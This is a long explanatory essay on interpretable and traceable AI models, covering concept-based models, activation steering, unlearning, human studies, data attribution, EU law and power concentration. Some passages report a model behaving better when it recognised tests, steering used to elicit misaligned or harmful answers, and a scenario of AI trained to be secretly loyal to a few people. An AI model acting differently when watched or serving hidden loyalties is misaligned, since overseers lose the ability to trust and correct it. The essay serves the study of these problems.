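In December 2025, Ismail and colleagues found that the accuracy of concept detection stayed flat across the three model sizes they tested. The later study may have picked up a trend that three sizes were too few to show. Even so, all four measures concern the concepts at the end of the network. One would expect a larger model to recognise topics better, because larger models are better at most text tasks. This doesn't make it easier to follow how the rest of the network, which is the part that grows, determines which concepts activate.

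### Do the labels drive the output?

A forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, objects that the model might only look interpretable. Guide Labs rewards the model for activating concepts that match the labels, so it could learn to activate those concepts while making its decisions some other way. The post calls this approach "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it.

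Guide Labs' design answers part of this objection. The concepts lie on the path to the output, so if someone changes only one concept's activation, the score changes by exactly the amount in the table, which isn't true of a post-hoc explanation.

But the three parts would add up to h whatever the labels were, because the residual is *defined* as h minus the other two. If the network activated "Texas" for no good reason, the residual would offset it exactly, and the model's answer would not change. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the residual could account for most of h, which would leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". In the design from December 2025, the output depended only on the known and unknown concepts, with no residual.

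A more informative test is therefore to remove the residual and see whether the model still works. Guide Labs randomly drops the residual during training so that the model learns not to depend on it. The company reports that the concepts supply over 84% of the contributions to the output, and that removing the residual has only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is fairly good evidence that the model's decisions don't bypass the concepts altogether.

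The 84% result is weaker evidence that the *names* explain the decisions, because it includes both known and unknown concepts. A model that made all its decisions through the 100,000 unknown concepts, and activated the known ones without using them, could pass the same test. Leakage is also possible, and Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. The formula would correctly predict what happens when someone changes that concept, but the name would still be incomplete.

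In Basu and colleagues' experiment, changing the concepts most associated with medical hazards altered many of the model's answers, but corrected no more of its mistakes than changing random concepts did. This is only indirect evidence about the concepts' names, because the researchers chose the hazard-related concepts by their activations in earlier cases, not by name. They also describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, whereas Madsen and colleagues classify only about 8% as medical.

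### Similar passages are not sources

Steerling-8B can also show training passages related to what it writes. The announcement describes these as the training data that "drove the output". The later paper describes them more carefully, as only similar to the output, and says the method doesn't measure their influence. Finding similar passages is easier than estimating influence, which is what influence functions do.

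To make the search possible, Guide Labs stored a list of 1,024 numbers for each of the 11 billion passages and compressed the lists into an index of about 808 gigabytes. In a test on 1,000 indexed passages, the search returned the passage itself in its first ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the index works, but the test does not measure whether the other results are useful.

Madsen and colleagues want similarity to reflect how the model itself represents text. But the stored numbers come from the separate network that assigned the concept labels, so a close match may reflect how that network represents text, which isn't necessarily how Steerling-8B does.

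### How far these models are from the frontier

Ismail and colleagues estimate training computation using a common rule of six operations per weight per token. For Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.5 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or some 300 times as many. Today's leading models are far more capable than GPT-4.

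Guide Labs can at least argue that its method would still add little to a model's size at that scale. The concepts account for 4% of Steerling-8B's weights, and Madsen and colleagues expect them to account for less than 1% in a frontier model. They also used smaller models to predict most of Steerling-8B's results. Their prediction for its loss was off by up to 0.11, or about 12% in perplexity, and one of their four measures of interpretability was harder to predict than the others.

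Weight-sparse models are much further behind. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of them up to the capability of GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the same rule, training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A sparse model that needed 100 to 1,000 times as many would take between 3 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶, more than GPT-4 took, and would be no more capable than GPT-3.

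## Whether understanding a model makes it easier to correct

People who accept a slightly less accurate model because they can read it usually expect to be able to correct it. Correcting a model means finding a fault, changing the model, and confirming that nothing else broke. An engineer can do all three in an afternoon with the points table at Ana's bank, because changing one line leaves the other four unchanged. With a language model, success at one step does not reliably predict success at the next. Researchers can often detect a concept inside the network without being able to control it, and they may miss side effects they didn't think to test for.

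### Asthma and the pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the project rejected its most accurate models, neural networks. On one set of patients, the networks scored 0.86 on the ranking measure from the X-ray study (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while logistic regression scored 0.77. On another set, the networks scored only about 0.02 higher.

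A less accurate method in the same project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. This rule was misleading because it reflected the intensive care that asthmatic patients usually received. The researchers assumed the networks had learned the same pattern.

The researchers knew how to repair the networks' asthma error, for example by deleting the asthma input and retraining, or by leaving asthmatic patients out of the training data. They decided against the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could change its asthma weight from negative to zero or positive.

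Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on another 4,352. The model had 46 curves, one for each input, and 10 grids for pairs of inputs. It scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on these data the readable model lost little or no accuracy.

The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary from the science association AAAS, Caruana's team believes the old network had also learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The readable rules used to check the network had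 exposed the asthma pattern but didn't include these others, so nobody had suspected them.

The additive model is easy to change because one term can be edited without altering the other 55. Suppose a patient's other inputs give her a score of −2.2, and asthma lowers it by 0.4 (both figures are invented). The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) then puts her risk of death at 6.9%. Setting the asthma curve to zero raises her predicted risk to 10%, and redrawing it so that asthma adds 0.4 raises it to 14%. A hospital that treats everyone below 8% at home would send her home under the original model but admit her under either edited version.

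It is harder to know what the new curve should be. The records can't show how often asthmatic patients die without intensive care if nearly all of them received it, so a doctor has to estimate this from other knowledge. Wheezing is a separate input, and its curve may also reflect some of the effect of the extra care. If the hospital deleted the asthma input and retrained the model, the wheezing curve might reflect more of that effect.

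A program that looked for wrong predictions could not have found the fault either, since the predictions were right. Caruana (2022) notes in a lecture that the unedited model is a good one for health insurers and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments. Someone had to look at the curve, know that asthma is dangerous for pneumonia patients, and know what the hospital planned to do with the prediction.

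### Detecting a concept and controlling it

A language model has no asthma curve to redraw, but researchers can steer it by changing its internal activations while it writes. One simple method compares the average activations for texts that contain a concept with those for texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the difference:

> new activations = old activations + α × (average with the concept − average without it)

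The number α sets the strength of the steering. Steering competes with two older ways of changing what a model writes, *prompting* (putting an instruction in the model's input) and *fine-tuning* (training the model further on examples of the desired behaviour).

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared all three on 500 concepts, using versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and a formula combined the ratings:

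> score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. A model therefore can't get a high score just by repeating the concept's name.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect whether a text contained the concept. These are some of the averages:

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
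|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for controlling them. This can happen because a direction in the activations may reliably accompany a concept without being the one the model's later layers use when generating text about it. When Wu and colleagues chose sparse autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly, to 0.157. The kind of brain scan Amodei wants might therefore find signs of deception without giving developers a good way to remove it.

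Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. Wu and colleagues had used automatic labels, which are often poor. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each feature. Their best features came close to LoRA but did worse than prompting. They point out that prompting is hard to beat because companies train these models to follow prompts. But they also call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right.

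Steering does better on some narrow tasks, such as judging whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared steering with fine-tuning on a 7-billion-weight model from Alibaba, using a measure that penalises being swayed by believability. In English, steering scored 95.0 and fine-tuning 98.6. In other widely used languages, steering was slightly ahead, with 85.4 against 84.6. But steering worked by suppressing the content of the argument, and the steered models did much worse on questions of fact.

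### Checking that nothing else broke

Side effects like this are common. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, with 15 measures that included knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. These are some of their results for the smaller model in English, again on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
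|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR (steering whose strength varies by token) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR, a newer method than those in AxBench, had a clearly stronger effect than prompting but lost more than four times as much relevance. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect, any steering method with a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage. The average weights all eleven equally, though a hospital might care far more about some than others. The damage also tended to grow when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish, although the intended effect usually survived.

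*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports larger losses. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompting, and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. Steering still matched or beat prompting at changing personality traits and producing misaligned behaviour, so it can be the stronger tool for a researcher who cares only about changing the model's behaviour.

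*Angular Steering* (2025) describes a less harmful method, which rotates the activations instead of adding to them. The researchers tested rotations at every 10 degrees around a full circle, and most models kept their accuracy on a set of standard benchmarks. The exception was a small model with 3 billion weights, which did worse over about a third of the circle.

Steering that passes a benchmark can still fail on new data, though, or harm abilities the benchmark doesn't test. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) looked for the strongest steering that kept the loss on chosen benchmarks within a fixed limit, then tested those settings on new data. With a limit of 1%, only 37.5% of the settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3%, 72.7% did.

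Developers may be able to predict which side effects to check for when they steer a model. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models, a total of 4,422 possible effects per model. Steering one behaviour often didn't affect a second in the same way as steering the second affected the first. Ong and colleagues could largely predict the side effects from the model's activations before any steering. This would shorten the list of things to check, but only among behaviours that someone has already named. With the additive model, an engineer who changes one of the 56 terms can see that the other 55 haven't changed.

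### Suppressing concepts in Steerling-8B

A model built around named concepts might be easier to correct. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes an experiment on the company's Steerling-8B, which uses such concepts to compute its output. Guide Labs staff took prompts about weapons, self-harm, manipulation and similar subjects from a public dataset. The unmodified model gave harmful answers to 80% of them.

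Guide Labs corrected the model in two ways. It suppressed the concepts that were active during a harmful answer, and it copied the pattern of concepts from the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposed it on the prompt. The share of harmful answers fell to 29%.

The company says this beats fine-tuning on 10,000 examples. But the comparison fine-tuned a different model, a LLaMA model with 8 billion weights, so some of the difference in results may come from the models. A better test would fine-tune Steerling-8B itself. And a 29% rate of harmful answers to such requests is still high.

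The post also gives no figures for harmless requests. This matters most for the second method, because a model with the refusal pattern imposed on it would presumably refuse harmless requests too, such as one for a recipe. The method would therefore have to be applied only to harmful prompts, and a filter that could reliably identify those could block them instead.

Basu and colleagues found that changing hazard-related concepts in Steerling-8B corrected no more medical mistakes than changing random ones. This seems to conflict with Guide Labs' results, but Guide Labs only had to stop the model from giving an answer, whereas Basu and colleagues needed it to give the right one. Suppressing a concept can be enough to stop an answer even if nobody understands how the model uses that concept.

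### Using internal evidence before a release

Steering can also help people find faults, even if it is too crude to fix them. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal signals that the model had recognised a situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising that they were tests, which nobody could have learned from the test results alone.

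Some of the extra misbehaviour could have been a side effect of the steering, since changing a network's activations can also disturb behaviour it wasn't meant to change. Anthropic released the model anyway. The finding mainly reduced how much confidence the model's good test results deserved.

### Removing what a model has learned

Steering works only while someone applies it. If a model has learned private data or instructions for making a weapon, its developers would prefer to remove the material permanently, which researchers call *unlearning*. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without the documents that contained it. This is very expensive for a large model, and it may still fail because other documents may contain the same facts.

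Methods that need less computation either train the model a little more so that it stops giving the unwanted answers, or weaken the internal features that respond to the topic. Jørgensen and Hansen call the second approach steering in the negative direction.

Such a removal is difficult to confirm. When Ana's bank deletes Boris's record from its nearest-neighbour model, no later prediction can depend on that record. But a network that stops answering questions about Boris may still hold the facts in its weights and have lost only its usual way of retrieving them. Researchers check for this by rewording the question, or by training the model slightly more and seeing whether the answer comes back. The answer often does come back, sometimes after training on only a few examples unrelated to the removed material.

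Unlearning is more useful as one safeguard among several than as proof that a model has lost the knowledge. It protects least when a company publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then do the extra training that restores the knowledge.

### Whether people use what they can see

The pneumonia example depended on someone looking at the asthma curve and recognising the problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether ordinary people benefit from seeing how a model works. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

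The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250. One group had no model. Each of the other four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either visible or hidden. All participants saw the same apartments, and everyone with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between those four groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

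People who could see the weights of the two-input model were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people with an eight-input black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were. The last two apartments were unusual, with more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high. People who could see the weights were less likely to correct these prices than people who couldn't.

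The later experiments suggest that the extra information distracted them. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights corrected its mistakes better than those in the first two. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights nearly disappeared.

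Unlike the pneumonia model, this model had no weights that looked wrong, since it is reasonable for an extra bathroom to raise an apartment's price. The fault was in applying the weights to an odd apartment. A loan officer at Ana's bank might likewise know the points table by heart and still overlook an applicant whom it doesn't suit. A warning about unusual cases would help more than knowing the table, and the bank could add one to a black box too.

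*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) measured how well people understood two interpretable models and two black boxes. One model of each type identified Portuguese students at risk of failing, and the other two estimated house values in a county in Washington State. The researchers asked people to predict a model's output and to name the input that mattered most. They collected 160 observations for each model.

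One study found no statistically significant difference between how well people did with interpretable models and with black boxes. If anything, they did better with black boxes. Many people who saw a diagram of a decision tree named the question at the top as the most important input, whether or not it was. SHAP explanations of the black boxes helped only when they didn't confuse people.

Bell and colleagues conclude that people can understand what a model does without understanding how it works. This is a fair reading of their results, but their tasks didn't involve finding a fault or changing the model. Someone could correctly predict that the pneumonia model would rate an asthmatic patient as low risk without realising that this rating was dangerous.

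### Experts with time to look

Supporters of interpretable models can reply that trained experts with time to inspect a model are quite different from online participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid people $2.50 to price apartments using a model they could not change. Con Edison's engineers knew manholes well and could get mistakes in the data and models fixed. Caruana and colleagues also had time to investigate when their heart rate curve looked strange, and they discovered that the records contained no rates between 40 and 120 because hospital staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

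This reply works well for experts who inspect a model before anyone uses it, but it is less convincing for experts who use a model on one case after another. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients from written case descriptions and X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. When they also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray behind the predictions, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between the two falls was small enough to be due to chance. The heat maps were post-hoc explanations, so a readable model might have done better, but medical training wasn't enough to protect the clinicians from a bad model.

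Experts may also lack the time to review a large model. A doctor who spends five minutes on each of the 56 terms in the pneumonia model can review it in less than five hours. At the same pace, she would need more than nine working weeks to review a second additive model that Caruana and colleagues built, which uses 4,456 terms to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms by how much they affect each patient's prediction and reading the most important ones first, which makes individual predictions easier to follow. But a fault like the one for asthma could remain among the thousands of terms that nobody has read.

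## Who gains power from opaque and from traceable models

A hospital can redraw the asthma curve only because it has the pneumonia model. Ana can't edit her bank's points table, even if she finds a mistake in it, and people whose writing went into a language model can't take it out. Andrew Trask, who heads the non-profit OpenMined, thinks this is a fault in how developers build AI. He believes that opaque models give too much power to whoever holds them, and that the remedy is to let the people who supply data decide which predictions it supports.

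### Copying and adding

OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* gives two reasons why contributors lose control. The first is that they hand over copies of their data. Once a hospital has given a company its patient records for training, the company can use them for any prediction it likes. A contract may forbid some uses, but the hospital can't see what the company does and has to trust it.

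The second is addition. Training changes a model's weights by adding up small adjustments, each calculated from some of the examples. Someone who sees only the weights can't tell whose data shaped them. OpenMined illustrates this with two sums, 1 + 6 = 7 and 2 + 5 = 7, where the 7 alone doesn't show which numbers were added. Contributors therefore don't know which answers rely on their data and can't withdraw it from the answers they object to, so whoever holds the model makes that decision for all of them.

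OpenMined wants *attribution-based control* instead. Trask and Strahm, in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, define it by two conditions:

1. Data owners can control which predictions their data supports.
2. Users can control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive.

Under such a system, a newspaper might let a model use its articles to answer questions about its reporting but not to imitate its columnists. A patient might choose to get answers drawn only from medical journals. Trask and Strahm also want data owners to earn money each time their data is useful, as musicians earn royalties.

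Publishing a model's weights meets neither condition. Everyone who downloads them gets the same full control the developer had, so the newspaper would have to persuade thousands of strangers to respect its wishes, and nobody could recall the copies. Open weights do take power from the developer, who can no longer cut users off or change the model without their consent, but that power goes to the users and not to the people who supplied the data.

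Companies might accept attribution-based control because they want more data. Trask and Strahm estimate that the world has digitised 180 zettabytes, over a million times the amount used to train the leading models, but this total includes data such as sensor readings and financial transactions. OpenMined estimates that people write about 3,500 times as much text in a year as the largest training sets contain.

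### What the sum leaves out

The argument about copying is hard to dispute. The argument about addition is weaker. Someone who has only the sum, 7, can't tell that it came from 1 and 6, but developers usually have their training data. If they know that they added 1 and 6, they can subtract the 6 again.

Subtraction fails in real training because each adjustment depends on the earlier ones. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each example in turn. The first example is 1, so the weight rises by 0.5. The second is 6, so the weight rises by half of the remaining 5.5, to 3.25. Subtracting the first example's 0.5 now leaves 2.75, but a model trained only on the second example would have ended at 3. Training a large network takes a great many such steps, and one example can affect every step after it.

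A large number of paths from examples to weights doesn't by itself make exact tracing hopeless, although OpenMined also argues that it does. It calculates that the number of paths grows as (w × n)^t, for w weights, n examples and t steps. For the million weights and 50,000 loans at Ana's bank, ten steps give about 10¹⁰⁷ paths. But a deep network also contains an astronomical number of paths from its early weights to its output, and the standard training algorithm adds up their effects in a single backward pass.

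Addition does not destroy all the information either. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed the attribution method TRAK mathematically and found that its approximations can cause significant errors, but that it still separates examples with a strong influence from those with a weak one. That may be enough to find the few documents that mattered most for an answer, but it would be a poor basis for royalties, which depend on the size of each contribution.

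Even perfect attribution wouldn't give anyone control. A newspaper that learned its articles had strongly influenced an answer would still need some way to take them out.

### Three hypotheses and some handwritten digits

OpenMined proposes replacing some of the addition with *concatenation*, which means writing 1 and 6 side by side instead of adding them. A network would still blend knowledge that nobody owns, such as grammar and arithmetic, but it would keep source-specific knowledge, such as a company's manufacturing process, in a separate section for each owner.

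OpenMined suggests using *differential privacy* to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart. This technique limits each source's effect on training and adds random noise, so that no one source can noticeably change the result. What a network still learns under these conditions must be common to many sources, and the rest would go into the owners' sections.

OpenMined says three parts of this plan still need testing: whether networks can separate common from source-specific knowledge with such privacy filters, whether developers can then divide the source-specific part by owner, and whether they can combine different owners' sections efficiently. Trask and Strahm are much more confident and call attribution-based control "an achievable present reality".

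Some of OpenMined's evidence comes from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades:

| Method | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 98.3% | 90% | 5.9 times |
| Separate training at sites with different data, then averaging | 98.69% | 96.29% | 2.8 times |
| PATE (networks trained on separate data vote, with added noise) | 99.2% | 98.5% | 1.9 times |

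OpenMined considers PATE's result close to the ordinary one. That is fair for many purposes, but PATE makes nearly twice as many mistakes. The bigger problem is that reading digits requires almost no knowledge that only one source has. Thousands of people write a 7 much the same way, but a fact about a rare disease may appear in only one hospital's records. Noise that hides each source's contribution would tend to hide that fact too.

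The RETRO model, which looks up passages in a database while it writes, is better evidence because it works with language. OpenMined notes that it matched GPT-3 with about one twenty-fifth as many weights. But RETRO's network had trained on much of the text it could look up, so its results don't show that a network can do well when knowledge from particular sources is only in the database. The comparison is also with a model from 2020. Today's commercial products show that lookups help far more capable models, but those models have also learned vast numbers of facts in training.

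### Separately trained modules in FlexOlmo

The nearest thing to a working system is a language model from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built it in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary model with 7 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each data owner takes a copy and adds a new module beside the model's existing blocks of neurons. The owner trains only this module, on its own data, and leaves the rest of the model frozen.
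3. The owner hands over the module and a list of numbers that summarises its data, but not the data.
4. The developers put all the modules into one model. At each layer, a *router* compares each token with the owners' lists, runs the four modules that match best and blends their outputs.

The owners train their modules separately, but the frozen public model serves as a shared anchor. In a version without this anchor, the average test score was 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

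FlexOlmo still adds its modules' outputs together, using weights set by a router. If the router gives the maths module a share of 60% and the public module 40%, the result is 0.6 times the maths module's output plus 0.4 times the public module's. But the model computes this sum anew for every token, so anyone running it can leave a module out beforehand. Inside each module, training has blended the owner's documents as thoroughly as in any other network.

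The full model has eight modules and 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion are active at a time. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks and report an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. Their printed averages imply a smaller gain of 24%, from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for FlexOlmo. In a smaller test with four modules, the score rose from 36.9 to 47.8, or 30%. Just over half of the gain in the full test came from mathematics and programming, where the public model had scored only 8.2 and 1.1.

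Keeping the data separate can reduce performance. In the smaller test, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 using about twice as much computing. With the same amount of computing as FlexOlmo, the jointly trained model was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3.

When Shi and colleagues also removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on other tasks. Removing a module guarantees that nothing the model learned from that owner's files remains, which nobody can guarantee after unlearning in an ordinary network. The guarantee doesn't cover other copies of the same material. If people had quoted the newspaper's articles on public websites, the public module might still have learned their content from those quotations.

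The researchers simulated the closed datasets with material they could get, including news stories from the web and old Reddit posts. No newspaper took part, so they haven't shown that owners would agree to contribute.

Owners also have to consider what a module reveals. The researchers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the maths data and let it try ten times to continue the text. It closely reproduced 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. That may be acceptable for maths problems but not for medical records, for which Shi and colleagues recommend differential privacy. *MetaMoE* (2026), which describes a rival system, adds that the list of numbers for the router reveals the average of the owner's private data. (FlexOlmo's owners adjust this list during training, so what they hand over isn't exactly the average.)

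### Who controls the shared core

FlexOlmo addresses the addition problem only between owners, and it doesn't solve the copying problem. Each owner hands over a module, and whoever runs the combined model can switch that module on or off for any question. The newspaper can ask for its module to be removed but can't enforce the request. OpenMined argues more generally that whoever has a copy of a model controls it, even if the model keeps its sources separate.

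The makers of the public core also choose its training data and decide which modules to include. Each owner's module is fitted to one particular core, so if the makers replace the core, the owners must retrain their modules. *FlexMoRE* (2026), a variant that needs fewer resources, lets owners contribute small add-ons to an existing module, most naturally the public one. This could let smaller organisations take part, but they would depend on the core even more.

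The people who wrote the trillion tokens of public text have no module to withdraw. The "data owner" may not be the author. Reddit restricted outside access to its users' posts in 2023, so under attribution-based control the company might well decide how models use what millions of other people wrote. Owners could also use their control against the public. A drug company might let its data inform answers about its products' benefits but not about their side effects.

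OpenMined would deal with copying by leaving each source on its owner's computers and having the model query it over a network, with encryption to protect both sides. Trask and Strahm compare the extra work to what websites already do for secure connections. This is plausible for a system that fetches a few documents per question, but much harder for one like FlexOlmo, which chooses modules in each of 32 layers for every token. A 500-token answer would take 16,000 consecutive exchanges, or more than five minutes at 20 milliseconds each. The owners could save time by putting their modules in one data centre, but they would then have to trust its hardware and operator.

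### Trade secrets in court

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep models opaque. Rudin points out that a firm that charges for each prediction could lose its business if customers learned that a few simple rules predict as well. Customers would have little reason to pay for a rearrest score that a clerk could work out from age, sex and prior offences. The firm also has less reason than the defendant to look for a better model, because it is the defendant who may go to prison when the score is wrong.

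US courts have tolerated this secrecy. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis contested his six-year prison sentence because the judge had cited his high COMPAS score. He argued that he couldn't challenge the score without knowing how the company calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the score wasn't the deciding factor and Loomis could check the answers on his questionnaire. It also required that judges receive written warnings about such scores, including one that the company keeps its method secret.

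Glenn Rodríguez couldn't show the parole board how much a wrong answer had changed his score, and a warning wouldn't have told the board either. Checking the answers is therefore not enough.

In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of 2025, the EU Court of Justice went further and gave the customer a right to an explanation she could understand. The court said that a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be. Ana's bank could do this without understanding its network, by rerunning it with lower debts. So the ruling gives customers reasons they can contest but puts little pressure on companies to use readable models.

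### The right to an explanation under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, creates a separate right to an explanation. When someone uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The Austrian case concerned automated decisions, but Article 86 also covers a loan officer who decides on the basis of the network's 31%. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes creditworthiness checks. The bank must provide the explanation, even though it may have bought the network from a company that won't tell it much.

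It is unclear when the right to an explanation in Article 86 takes effect. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with exceptions that don't include Article 86. On a literal reading, the right already applies. But the EU postponed the rules that classify such systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. A bank could argue that no system officially counts as high-risk yet, and a court may have to decide.

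The delay also postpones the duty, in Article 26 of the Act, to inform people that such a system is involved in decisions about them. For sixteen months, Ana may therefore have a right to ask for an explanation without the bank having any duty under the Act to tell her that an AI system was involved.

### When people can't use what they learn

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that disclosure doesn't by itself hold anyone to account. People may see how a system works but have no power to change it. Disclosure can also shift the work of supervision onto individuals who lack the time and training, and a company can hide the important facts among many unimportant ones. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold the whole system accountable, including the people and institutions around the code.

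Suppose the bank publishes its points table and Ana disagrees with the 3 points for a missed payment. Publication helps her if she can go to a bank with a different table. If every bank in the country buys the same table from one credit agency, they will all refuse her, and the table only shows her why. The agency would have great power over who gets credit, even though its model would be perfectly interpretable.

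People who can't use information about a model may still benefit if someone else can use it for them. Most defendants couldn't have analysed thousands of COMPAS scores, but journalists and researchers did. Disclosure to a regulator, a court or a newspaper can protect many people who will never read a model, if those institutions can force a change.

### Gaming a published table

Lenders often say that applicants would cheat if they knew the rules. At Ana's bank, an applicant could borrow money for a week, present it as savings, and get the loan by cutting their score from 5 to 3, without becoming any less likely to default. An applicant who pays off debts to cut 2 points is also responding to the scoring table, but has probably become a safer borrower.

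Rudin argues that if people can easily game a model, its designers probably chose the wrong inputs. The bank could replace the savings line with the average balance over the past year, which is much harder to fake. This argument works less well for fraud detection, where criminals adapt to whatever the bank measures and a public list of warning signs would help them.

Secrecy also hinders some people more than others. A broker who submits hundreds of applications a year can learn roughly what the bank rewards and sell that knowledge, but Ana can't learn it from her single application.

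### Power from computing and distribution

Training a leading model takes more computing than most organisations can afford, whatever the model's form. Even FlexOlmo's modest core took 512 specialised chips three days and about 4 × 10²² operations to train. GPT-4 took roughly 500 times as many operations. If a frontier model had a shared core and separate modules, one of a few large companies would probably have to build the core.

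Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, worries that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier of AI. He wants a research commons with enough resources to compete, which would spread computing power as well as information, but he doesn't favor openness regardless of the consequences. Companies that control phones, search engines or office software also decide which AI most people see, and they could keep that advantage even if they published every model weight.

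The forum post *Extreme power concentration* describes a more basic problem. Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could work slowly. If AI does their work, these people lose their leverage. A ruler with a robot army wouldn't need human soldiers, even if the robots were fully interpretable.

Better tools for reading and steering models could make this worse. The post assumes that AI systems reliably do what their operators want, and interpretability research may help make that true. The same method that suppresses a concept linked to weapons could suppress criticism of a government. A company could also slightly strengthen a feature for its own products, much as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge, and a user who sees only the text might never notice. Outsiders could look for such changes if they had the tools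 and the weights, but with a closed model only the developer has both.

### AI systems secretly loyal to a few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes an extreme case in which a few people inside an AI company or a government could train a model to serve them secretly while it behaves normally for everyone else. If armies and ministries adopted the model, those people might be able to seize power without persuading many others to help. If the company used the model to build its next one, it might also train that model to be loyal to them too.

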